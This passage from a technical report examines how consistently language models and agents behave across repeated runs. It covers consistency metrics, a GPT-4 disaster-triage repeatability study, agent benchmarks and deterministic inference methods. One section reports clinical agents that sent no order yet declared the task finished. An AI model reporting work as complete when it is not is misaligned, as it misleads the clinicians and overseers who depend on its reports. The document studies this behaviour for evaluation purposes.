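Two planners with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k values. Suppose both face five tasks. The steady planner always succeeds on four of them and never on the fifth. The erratic planner succeeds 80% of the time on every task.

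| | Steady planner | Erratic planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass^5, averaged over tasks | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Chance that two runs on a task differ in success | 0 | 0.32 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, call mean success the least informative way to report reliability, partly because it doesn't show how bad the failures are. They recommend reporting how often all repeated trials succeed, and count a trial as a success only if it also leaves the system's records correct and causes no side effects.

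The last row of the table is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. For each task, they find the share of runs that succeeded, $\hat p$, and turn it into a score:

$$\text{task score} = (2\hat p - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks. A planner that fails every task every time also scores 1, because the measure is designed to separate consistency from ability. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the success rate. It also depends only on whether each run succeeds. If success meant finding the lowest total time, a planner that alternated between the two 18-minute plans would score 1, even though crew B's destination would change between runs.

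With few runs, the score is too generous. An estimated success rate has a variance of $p(1-p)/K$, and squaring $2\hat p - 1$ adds four times that variance to the expected result:

$$E\left[(2\hat p - 1)^2\right] = (2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

A planner that succeeds half the time should score 0, but with five runs its expected score is 0.2. Five runs cannot split evenly, so no task can score below 0.04. With five runs, the erratic planner's expected score would be 0.49 instead of 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task, so their scores are inflated, especially for models that often succeed on some runs and fail on others.

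Two runs differ in success with probability $2p(1-p)$, and $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$, so outcome consistency is 1 minus twice the pairwise disagreement about success. Calculating that disagreement from pairs of separate runs removes the inflation, although an individual task can then score below zero. According to the paper, an earlier preprint stated this calculation incorrectly, so comparisons with older figures need some care.

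### Differences in steps, time and cost

Pairwise disagreement treats a plan with one changed step as being just as different as a plan with every step changed. Edit distance measures how far apart two plans are. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of actions into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer sequence. The distances from the most common crew plan, A1 B2 C3, are:

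| Plan | Changes needed | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| A1 B3 C2 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| A2 B1 C3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| A1 B2 B3 (invalid) | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |

The average edit distance over all 45 pairs is 0.47. The invalid plan is closest to the most common plan, and the other 18-minute plan is twice as far from it. A small edit distance therefore does not show that a change is harmless.

Equivalent plans can also look different because the planner lists their actions in a different order. C3 A1 B2 is the same plan as A1 B2 C3 if the crews leave together, but the edit distance between them is 0.67. An evaluator can avoid this by sorting the assignments before comparing them. Sorting would be wrong where the order matters, for instance if a crew has to collect equipment before going to an incident.

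Rabanser and colleagues measure how much runs differ in the order of their actions and in how often each type of action occurs. They compare the orders using edit distance, and the proportions of each type using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the proportions are identical. Suppose one run looks up two travel times and then sends three crews, while another looks up a time, sends a crew, looks up the second time and sends the other two crews. The divergence is 0, but the edit distance is 0.4 (two edits divided by five actions).

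The spread in time and cost across runs can be measured with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean and so allows comparison between seconds, dollars and tokens. If four runs of a planner take 20 seconds and a fifth takes 70, the mean is 30 seconds, the standard deviation is 20 and the coefficient is 0.67. Rabanser and colleagues average the coefficients for different resources and convert the result to a score with $e^{-CV}$, which would give 0.51 here. In a dispatch office, the 70-second run matters more than the average spread, so evaluators should also report the longest time or a high percentile.

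This score includes only successful runs, to keep variation in cost separate from failure. That is reasonable for budgeting, but it would leave out a run that took ten minutes to return an invalid plan, even though people at the incidents would have waited those ten minutes.

Repeated runs can produce different plans of nearly equal quality. The nine valid crew plans have a mean total of 18.1 minutes and a standard deviation of 0.3 minutes, but the pairwise disagreement over all ten runs is 0.71.

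### The gage method

Manufacturers faced a similar measurement problem long before language models. If two workers measure a metal part with the same gauge and get different lengths, the cause could be the gauge or the workers. In a gage repeatability and reproducibility study ("gage" is the American spelling), several workers each measure the same set of parts several times. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then divides into three components:

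$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{parts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeatability}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reproducibility}}$$

The first component comes from real differences between the parts. Repeatability here covers repeat measurements by one worker, and reproducibility covers differences between workers.

Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 in September 2023, in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (2024). They used START, a simple flowchart for triage (sorting patients by urgency) in disasters, which labels each patient red (immediate), yellow (delayed), green (able to walk) or black (dead or not expected to survive). Written descriptions of 391 simulated patients replaced the parts, and nine prompts by disaster physicians replaced the workers. They submitted each of the 3,519 combinations ten times at the default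 temperature, for 35,190 requests in all.

They scored the colours from 1 for red to 4 for black and calculated the range, the highest score minus the lowest, within each set of ten answers. From the average range they estimated the standard deviation:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the same prompt | 0.17 | 14% |
| Changing the prompt | 0.091 | 4.2% |
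| Differences between patients | not given | 81% |

The method has standard limits for combined repeatability and reproducibility. An instrument is adequate for general use below 10%, adequate for low-risk use between 10% and 30%, and inadequate above 30%. GPT-4's rating depends on whether these limits apply to variance or to standard deviation, which Franc and colleagues do not specify. Their 14% and 4.2% are shares of variance, because they are in roughly the same ratio as the squares of 0.17 and 0.091. They add up to about 18%, which would make GPT-4 adequate for low-risk use. But quality engineers usually apply the limits to standard deviations. On that scale the combined figure is the square root of 0.18, or about 43%, which makes GPT-4 inadequate.

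The raw counts are easier to interpret. GPT-4 gave the same answer all ten times for 1,735 of the 3,519 combinations, or 49.3%. Even a small chance of a different answer on each request can produce a figure this low. If every combination had a 93% chance of getting its usual answer on each request, only about half would get ten identical answers. The 93% is only an illustration, since real combinations surely differ from one another.

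Most changes were between neighbouring scores, but in 99 combinations the range was 3, so the same prompt produced both a red label (first in line for treatment) and a black label (left untreated) for the same patient.

Only 27 of the 391 patients (6.9%) got the same label from all nine prompts on every run. The fall from 49.3% to 6.9% overstates the effect of prompt wording, because labels have far more chances to differ across 90 runs than across ten.

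Repeatable prompts were not necessarily accurate. GPT-4 matched the experts' label 63.9% of the time overall, but 54.4% of the time with the prompt that varied least between runs, the second-lowest accuracy of the nine prompts. Shyr and colleagues found no correlation between repeatability and accuracy in medical diagnosis.

The study's tables mostly support its figures. The average range is 0.63 whether calculated from the table of combinations or the table of prompts. However, dividing this by 3.08, the standard conversion factor for samples of ten, gives a standard deviation of 0.20, somewhat above the published 0.17. The article also prints the combined standard deviation as "0.19%" instead of 0.19, and in one place gives the number of combinations as 391.

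The percentages depend on the set of patients as well as on GPT-4's behaviour. If the patients were more similar, the differences between them would account for less of the total variation, and the same run-to-run variation would account for more. The 14% therefore describes GPT-4 on this set of patients. Scoring the colours from 1 to 4 also treats each step as equally large, although confusing yellow with green is a different kind of mistake from confusing green with black.

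A related method, generalizability theory, can separate more sources of variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates it on simulated data in which language models rate pieces of writing. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, at about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The largest source of error was disagreement between models about which pieces were better, which repeated runs of one model could not have revealed. The same kind of interaction can occur between prompts and patients. If a model rates the first of two patients as more urgent under one prompt and the second as more urgent under another, the average ratings for the two prompts may be equal, so comparing averages would show no effect of wording.

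Studies also calculate "reproducibility" in different ways. Dalla Pria and colleagues found that GPT-5's reproducibility across five wordings was higher than its repeatability with one wording, which seems impossible if rewording can only add variation. Their repeatability score compares individual answers, while their reproducibility score compares the average of 30 answers to each wording. Averaging removes much of the variation between runs, which probably explains the result.

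GPT-4 is now several generations old, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the full gage study with a model from 2025 or 2026. An exact repeat would be difficult because the study's simulated patients are not public, as Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syn-STARTS*. They have released 2,000 artificial START cases that could be used instead. Their own tests measured how much accuracy varied between different sets of cases rather than repeatability.

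In the closest recent test, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026, *ALLMTS*) ran GPT-5.2 ten times on each of 50 telephone-triage cases. When the model chose among five levels of urgency without outside guidance, it gave the same answer all ten times in 80% of the cases. The figure for GPT-4 was 49.3%, but the cases, categories and prompts were different, so the newer model may not account for the whole improvement.

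The model was right on all ten runs in 28 cases, wrong on all ten in 12, and right on only some runs in the other 10 cases. Its mean accuracy was 66% and its pass^10 was 56%. If the same errors had been spread evenly over the cases, pass^10 would have been below 2%. Most of the model's errors were therefore repeatable, and running the model again, even ten times, would not have revealed the errors in those 12 cases.

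## How much do current systems vary from run to run?

The best current models answer short, simple questions about equally well each time. On longer tasks, two runs of the same system typically have different outcomes between one-eighth and one-quarter of the time, and small models can be far less consistent. Most of these figures are based only on whether each run succeeded, so they leave out cases where two successful runs produced different plans.

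### Short questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly four times each averaged 85.8%.

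Most of that drop probably comes from the variants rather than the repeats. A model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of groups if its errors occurred at random. If it instead failed the same 3% of questions every time, and those questions were all in different groups, the figure would be 88%. The best models came close to 88%, which suggests that their errors mostly recur on the same questions.

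Weaker models did much worse, and one got all 16 answers right in only 18.6% of groups. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the questions are harder for models than a random selection would be. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results may be too pessimistic for a dispatch request that contains only text.

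A single run can fail to show a large difference between two models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one set on every run, whereas GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them in all three of its runs. The margins of error on their first-run scores overlapped, so one run of each would not have clearly separated the models.

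### Research and programming

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) tested whether agents reach the same conclusion from the same data. Each agent received 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, then had to build a forecasting model and decide whether the model would beat the historical average. Liu ran each of four agents three times on 40 of these datasets, half of which contained no real predictor.

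Two runs on identical data reached different conclusions 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the rate was 47%, close to the 50% that coin tosses would give. That rate is calculated from how often all three of its runs agreed, which was on 45% of the datasets without a predictor and 15% of those with one.

Changing the instructions had a larger effect than repeating the run. In a separate experiment, Liu added one sentence saying either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that it suggested forecasting was very unlikely to work. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted success for 61% of datasets with the optimistic sentence and 32% with the sceptical one. For GPT-6.1 Terra, the figures were 87% and 34%. Some change is reasonable because earlier research is evidence, but the data were the same in both cases.

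An agent given a written plan can still produce different outcomes from run to run. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) had four models try to repair 497 real software faults, three times each. The instructions always contained the same four steps: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, fix it and test the fix. GPT-5 mini had the same outcome on all three runs for 401 faults, but DeepSeek-R1 did so for only 287. The agent software did not enforce the plan, and the models often skipped steps or changed their order.

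The paper also reports statistically significant differences between whole runs and treats them as confirmation of nondeterminism, but they may have another cause. The paper used McNemar's test, which compares the number of faults that only the first run repaired with the number that only the second repaired. Ordinary random variation should make these two numbers roughly equal, so a significant difference suggests that one run went better overall, perhaps because the conditions had changed.

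### Scheduling and allocation

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these tests to the crew problem. It covers operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as routing, scheduling and allocation. An agent receives a written brief and several data files, then writes a program that produces a plan. A hidden checker rejects any plan that breaks a constraint and passes a valid plan only if its quality is close enough to that of a reference solution.

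Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on all 107 tasks:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Average pass rate | Passed at least once | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 39.6% | 18 | 7 |
| Medium | 41 | 28.5% | 18 | 6 |
| Hard | 34 | 13.7% | 11 | 1 |

The overall pass rates were fairly stable, with a standard deviation of at most 6.5 percentage points at any level of difficulty. However, the agent passed different tasks each time. It passed 11 hard tasks at least once, but nine of those only once. If it had had a 13.7% chance of passing each hard task on every run, it would have passed about 12 at least once and probably none on all runs. The actual results were close to that, so one success on a hard task gave little reason to expect another.

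The other models in the comparison had only one run each. GPT-5.4 came first with 38 passes and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 37. DeepSeek's results imply that its total has a run-to-run standard deviation of about three tasks. If the two leaders varied by a similar amount, a second run could easily have reversed their order.

The three studies can be put on the same scale because each used three runs and a yes-or-no outcome. Pairwise disagreement is therefore two-thirds of the share of cases whose outcome changed between runs.

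| System | Cases | Outcome changed between runs | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 forecasting datasets | 7 | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 forecasting datasets | 9 | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 40 forecasting datasets | 12 | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 forecasting datasets | 28 | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 107 operations research tasks | 33 | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini | 497 software faults | 96 | 13% |
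| DeepSeek-V3 | 497 software faults | 174 | 23% |
| Devstral-small | 497 software faults | 189 | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 497 software faults | 210 | 28% |

Readers cannot use the table to rank models that did different tasks. Runs would rarely disagree on very easy or impossible tasks, since they would all succeed or all fail.

Results can still vary from run to run when a language model decides how to use a deterministic solver. In *Large Language Model Assisted Transportation Planning through a Differentiable User Equilibrium Layer* (2026), agents adjusted the settings of a traffic model to make its predictions match observed traffic. Their accuracy varied substantially over five runs on identical data, even when they had a verified solver, because a language model may choose different settings to try in each run. Agents that also received exact gradients, which show how a small change in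 each setting affects the error, reached nearly the same accuracy every time.

In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) tested having a model write an algorithm once and then using that algorithm for every case. GPT-5.6 Sol's algorithms matched or beat the best published method on almost all the inventory, queueing and product-selection problems tested. Two requests could still produce different algorithms, but an organisation could choose one and keep using it.

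None of these studies covers emergency dispatch, and repeated-run tests of crew dispatch with 2026 models appear to be very scarce. The study closest in subject is the telephone-triage test of GPT-5.2, in which the model rated one patient at a time and never had to divide crews among several patients.

### Larger and newer models

Models have become much more capable over the past two years, but not much more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and ran each one five times per task. They used the 165 GAIA tasks, which required web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature to 0 except for the reasoning models, which lacked that option and ran on their defaults.

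Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. The amount of computation they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Over the two years of model releases, overall reliability, which also includes robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, and so vary more in which one they use. The scoring may also contribute, because a model with a 10% chance of success on every task scores 0.64 for outcome consistency, while one with a 50% chance scores 0. As a model improves, its consistency score can therefore fall until it succeeds on most runs.

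The older models in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* show a similar pattern. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.92 for using the same tools in the same order, and the larger GPT-4.1 scored 0.91. For passing the same arguments to those tools, they scored 0.81 and 0.69. With only 19 tasks, these differences are within the margin of error, but they don't suggest that the larger model was more consistent.

The order of actions was more stable in this study than in the one by Rabanser and colleagues, probably because the tasks were short. Even the hard ones needed only about three tool calls on average, so few different orders were possible.

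The clarity of the user's request affected consistency more than the choice of model did. Scheduling tasks, such as finding a free slot in a calendar, scored 0.91 for tools and 0.77 for arguments. Deliberately vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", scored 0.79 and 0.52. The choice of model made no significant difference to the consistency of the arguments. A dispatcher might therefore gain more from stating whether to minimise the total wait or the longest wait than from switching models.

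### Medical orders that change

*Same Patient, Different Order* examined how an agent's actions differed between runs, which success rates do not show. Two small models worked with the hospital records of real patients, with identifying details removed. They read a patient's data and then sent requests to order tests, prescribe drugs, refer patients or record measurements. Each model attempted 50 tasks five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in all.

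Two runs match only if they send orders with the same set of payloads (the content of the requests) to the same endpoints (the addresses that receive them). A run that sends nothing therefore differs from a run that sends an order. The comparison includes every field, even the time of the order, but this did not inflate the measured variation because no group of runs differed only in the time and status fields.

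To check whether the choice of endpoint matters, the researchers sent an identical request to two of the endpoints that agents had used. The record server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. The agents could not learn this during the test, because the benchmark reports success for any request in a readable format and never forwards their orders to the server.

A group is the five runs of one task. The table counts only groups in which at least one run sent an order.

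| | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, temperature 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs sent no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Medical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass-or-fail verdict differed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Average pairwise disagreement | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

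With Llama at the higher temperature, the orders differed in all 43 groups. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure, the upper number. A second entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure, the lower number, and a third entered 77 under that code. In a task about low magnesium, one run requested a gram of medication and another only recorded an observation.

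The verdict stayed the same in 22 of those 43 groups, with five failures in each. A pass-or-fail verdict treats all wrong answers alike. A missing prescription and a prescription for the wrong drug both count as failures, though the first may delay treatment and the second may harm the patient directly.

Across both models and temperatures, 38 groups of runs had different orders but the same verdict within each group. Every run failed in 36 of these groups. In the other two, every run passed, and the orders differed only in the label attached to an identical procedure code. The study therefore shows that these agents failed in different ways, but it found no task on which an agent always succeeded while changing the medical content of its orders.

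Missing orders would be particularly hard to notice. In the 26 groups where only some runs sent an order, 72 runs sent none, and in 61 of those the agent still declared that it had finished. Some of these runs may have been correct not to send an order, since a few kinds of task required one only if a test result was low or out of date.

These rates do not apply to the best current systems. Both models have fewer than ten billion parameters and were quantised, meaning each parameter was rounded to four bits to save memory. The agents also had to write their own requests in a strict format, which caused many of the errors. A later version of the benchmark supplies ready-made tools, and GPT-4.1 succeeded on 91% of its tasks.

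The study also tested 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting at temperature 0. When the server handled one request at a time, each combination produced the same text in all 20 runs, so the differences in the table came from random sampling. When the server processed other requests at the same time, four of the 12 combinations produced more than one text, as the batch explanation predicts. One prompt about a deteriorating patient produced three different texts, but all three recommended the same urgent action.

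### Advice in a military crisis

Researchers were already worried about this variation in 2024, when models were much weaker. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise a US president during a fictional confrontation with China over Taiwan. They ran 20 simulations per model, each collecting 20 free-form answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.

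They scored each pair of answers with a language model that compares meanings. A score of 0 means the texts are identical, and 1 usually means they are unrelated. To calibrate the scale, they altered some ordinary texts and compared them with the originals. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, changing the sentence structure gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance, and all five models tended to give answers that differed by at least that much.

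One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second proposed $200 million for automated defences and permission to use flares or sound cannons against approaching vessels. Both also recommended involving the United Nations and talking to the other side, so the answers were more alike than the score suggests.

Lowering the temperature reduced the differences, but for the OpenAI models the differences were still substantial at 0.2. For most of the models, rewording the prompt at temperature 0 without changing its meaning produced about as much variation as raising the temperature to 0.2. Answers were more consistent when the prompt asked for a response to one specific incident, perhaps because fewer responses made sense. All five models are now several generations old, so the scores are a poor guide to how much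 current models vary.

### Which differences matter

Variation between runs matters if it changes who gets help or how soon, for example if only some runs send a referral. It is harmless if everyone affected ends up in the same position. In the clinical study, some runs labelled a referral "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and others "Orthopedic surgery referral", but the code and procedure were the same.

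Success rates cannot reliably tell these cases apart. In the ten runs of the crew planner, 32 of the 45 pairs of plans have different assignments. If success means a valid plan with the lowest total wait, only 16 of those 32 pairs differ in success. In 15 of the remaining pairs, both plans succeed with a total wait of 18 minutes but assign crews differently. The last pair is the 19-minute plan and the invalid plan, which both count as failures, although only the invalid plan leaves a crew idle while a caller waits.

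The disagreement rates for programming and operations research have the same limitation. Two staff rosters that both pass the checker count as agreement, even if they put different people on the night shift. Plans must differ at least as often as their pass-or-fail results do, and they could differ much more often. No one seems to have published a measurement of that gap for current models on allocation tasks.

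## Can a model be made to give the same plan every time, and at what cost?

An organisation that runs an open model on its own servers can make the model return the same plan every time it receives an identical request. The main drawback is that the model runs more slowly. In published tests, the work took from about 1.25 times to more than three times as long with batch-invariant kernels. Customers of hosted models generally cannot get the same guarantee, because they do not control the servers.

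### What an operator can fix

Each setting removes one cause of variation and leaves the others in place:

| Measure | What it keeps the same | Customer of a hosted model | Operator of its own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | The rule for picking a token | Unavailable on many reasoning models | Yes |
| Fixed seed | The random numbers | Rarely, and without a guarantee | Yes |
| Pinned model version | The model's learned parameters | Often, until the provider retires it | Yes |
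| Fixed hardware and software | The arithmetic for a given batch | No | Yes |
| One request at a time | The batch size | No | Yes, but it wastes capacity |
| Batch-invariant kernels | The arithmetic for any batch | Only if the provider uses them | Yes, with supported models and chips |

A fixed seed lets an operator keep random sampling and still get the same answer again. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how SGLang, a free program for running language models, does this. It adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest result:

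$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

As before, $z_i$ is the token's logit and $T$ is the temperature. SGLang computes $u_i$, a number between 0 and 1, from the seed. Over many seeds, this method picks each token as often as the softmax formula would, but a given seed always gives the same result.

In the crew problem, "2" had a logit about 0.2 higher than "3" as the destination for crew B. Suppose the seed produces the random numbers 0.3 for "2" and 0.6 for "3". At temperature 1, the scores become 0.2 − 0.19 = 0.01 and 0 + 0.67 = 0.67, so crew B goes to incident 3 on every run with that seed, even though the model gives incident 2 a slightly higher probability.

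Processing one request at a time fixes the batch size without special kernels. SGLang describes the results as only "mostly deterministic", and that requires also turning off the cache that reuses work from earlier prompts with the same beginning. Processing requests singly also leaves most of a busy server's capacity unused. In a test by Gond and colleagues, ten simultaneous requests produced 845 tokens per second in total and eleven produced 931, so the extra request did not slow the others. A dispatch office with a private machine and a few requests an hour might accept the unused capacity.

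### What hosted models allow

OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* now marks the seed setting as deprecated. The company recommends a newer API, Responses, for new projects, but a user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* says that Responses has no seed setting.

The temperature setting is disappearing too, and not every service rejects it openly as Anthropic's does. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores it for recent Claude models, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* and *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. APIYI, a reseller, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returns an error if a request sets the temperature, while one of APIYI's unofficial routes to the model accepts the setting and ignores it. An error is safer for the customer, because if the service silently ignores a temperature of 0, a dispatcher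 may wrongly believe that random sampling is off.

Customers can still pin many models by asking for a dated version, such as GPT-5.2 of December 11, 2025. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a default version of that model with no date in its name. Pinning also doesn't last, because providers retire old models. OpenAI set July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5.1-Codex, for example. After a shutdown, customers can no longer rerun an old request on the model that answered it.

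A customer can get the same plan from any model by saving the first plan and returning it whenever exactly the same request arrives. This doesn't help with new requests, and if the first plan was bad, the customer will keep getting it.

An office that needs the model itself to be repeatable therefore has to use an open one. The two main free programs for running open models, SGLang and vLLM, both offer a deterministic mode. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a single option that turns on batch-invariant operations and sets a default seed of 42. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar option and lists dozens of tested models, including DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. According to an earlier version of the vLLM page, the option required Nvidia's H100 generation of chips or newer, but it now also works on older Nvidia chips and on some from AMD and Intel.

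vLLM still labels the feature as beta, and operators should test it on their own machines. As monishver11 reports in *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, one of vLLM's own tests failed intermittently on Nvidia L4 chips with batch invariance switched on, although it passed on other hardware. The test compared ordinary generation with speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together.

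### Keeping the order of addition fixed

A language model adds up long lists of numbers during normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels for all three so that the order in which a request's numbers are added never depends on batch size.

Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the sum of their squares. The batch-invariant kernel computes each token's entire sum on a single core, one of the GPU's many processors. If the batch is small, this leaves some cores idle, whereas an ordinary kernel would split the sums to use them.

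A matrix multiplication kernel divides the grid of results into tiles and shares them among the cores. Ordinary libraries choose the tile size based on the shape of the matrices, and for some shapes they also split each sum. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for every shape and never splits a sum. A 1,024 by 1,024 grid divided into 128 by 128 tiles has only 64 tiles, so 50 of the 114 cores on the H100 chips that Gond and colleagues used would be idle.

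Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens to compute the next one, so its sums lengthen as the text grows. Leaving each sum to one core would be very slow for long texts, so kernels usually split it into enough equal pieces to keep the cores busy, and that number depends on the load. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the pieces instead. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250, whereas the batch-invariant one always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The server also has to store the data for new tokens alongside the old before it starts adding. Otherwise the order of addition could depend on whether it had processed the prompt all at once or in parts.

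### How much slower it is

The measured cost varies widely:

| Test | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant kernels | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines: 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens, Qwen3-8B | 26 s | 42 s | 62% |
| LMSYS: 256 answers of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B | 34.7 s | 44.1 s | 27% |
| Gond and colleagues: median response at 12 requests per second, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.15 s | 4.64 s | 116% |
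| Zhao and colleagues: 300 requests of mixed length, Qwen3-235B | 37 s | 124 s | 235% |

Thinking Machines' first version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel brought this down to 42. The company had not tried hard to optimise it. LMSYS built on the same kernels and measured an average slowdown of 34% with its two fastest attention methods, but still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

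The test results differ partly because the slowdown depends on the shape of the matrices. Thinking Machines found that its matrix multiplication kernels ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on matrices from a Llama model and found that peak speed was 63% lower.

Heavy load also slows responses, because requests queue when a server cannot keep up. When Gond and colleagues raised the rate from 12 to 18 requests per second, the median response time rose from 2.15 to 2.84 seconds with ordinary kernels and from 4.64 to 10.6 seconds in SGLang's deterministic mode. Deterministic planning on a shared server could therefore be slowest during a major incident, when many dispatchers need plans at once.

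### Cheaper methods

LLM-42, which Gond and colleagues published in January 2026, lets each user choose whether a request has to be deterministic. For those that do, it works as follows:

1. The server processes the prompt in a way that does not depend on other requests, then generates a run of tokens with ordinary kernels in whatever batch is convenient.
2. It recomputes those tokens in a separate pass that always has the same size. The order of addition is therefore always the same too.
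3. If the two versions match, the server releases the tokens. If they don't, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that point and generates the rest again.

If the fast version sends crew B to incident 3 and the recomputed version sends it to incident 2, the server replaces the "3" with "2" and continues from there. The check takes much less time than the original generation because the GPU can process many known tokens at once. Each check also yields at least one new token, so the process cannot get stuck.

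In one test, a single deterministic request joined ten ordinary ones. SGLang's deterministic mode forced all eleven through the slow kernels and produced 415 tokens per second. LLM-42 produced 911, close to the server's 931 without any deterministic requests. At 12 requests per second, with 2% of them deterministic, the median response took 2.21 seconds instead of 2.15. That median covers all the requests, so it is a poor measure of how long the deterministic ones took.

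Larger checks force the server to regenerate more tokens, because one mismatch discards everything after it. The server regenerated about 7% of its tokens with checks of 32 tokens and 46% with checks of 256. But small checks use the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests together.

Zhao and colleagues tested LLM-42 on other models and found that it discarded more of its fast tokens. The share was 18% for Qwen3-8B, 24% for Qwen3-32B and 45% for a mixture-of-experts model about the size of Qwen3-32B. They suggest that the share was higher for the mixture-of-experts model because rounding errors changed its choice of experts. When every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was slower in their tests than vLLM's batch-invariant kernels. Under the same condition, Gond and colleagues had found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads,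 but they measured speed on only one small model.

Zhao's group released a competing system, CoRun, in August 2026. It relies on the fact that most ordinary kernels are position-invariant, meaning a request gets the same result anywhere in a batch as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore keeps the size constant by processing each prompt alone, then generating tokens in batches of exactly 256, with dummy entries filling any empty places. For the few operations that lack position invariance, such as combining results from several GPUs, it fixes the order of addition.

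In a batch of 32 requests, generating one token for each took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. At those speeds, a dispatcher would wait about 39, 177 or 65 seconds, respectively, for a plan that took 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer. Across all the workloads, CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

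CoRun suits a server that is always busy. With only one active request, it became slower than the batch-invariant kernels once the fixed batch size exceeded 64, because nearly all the work went into dummy entries. A dispatcher who is the only person using the server at 3 a.m. would be better off with batch-invariant kernels or LLM-42. Zhao and colleagues recommend LLM-42 for services whose load varies.

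In the paper's test of determinism, each of three models answered 32 prompts, first one at a time and then together, and at most eight tokens per answer were compared. That is a short test, since the first difference in the Thinking Machines experiment did not appear until the 103rd token. But the probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly at every step, which is much stronger evidence than matching words. The paper also proves that the method works if the kernels behave as described and the hardware, software and number of GPUs stay the same.

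### What an identical answer is worth

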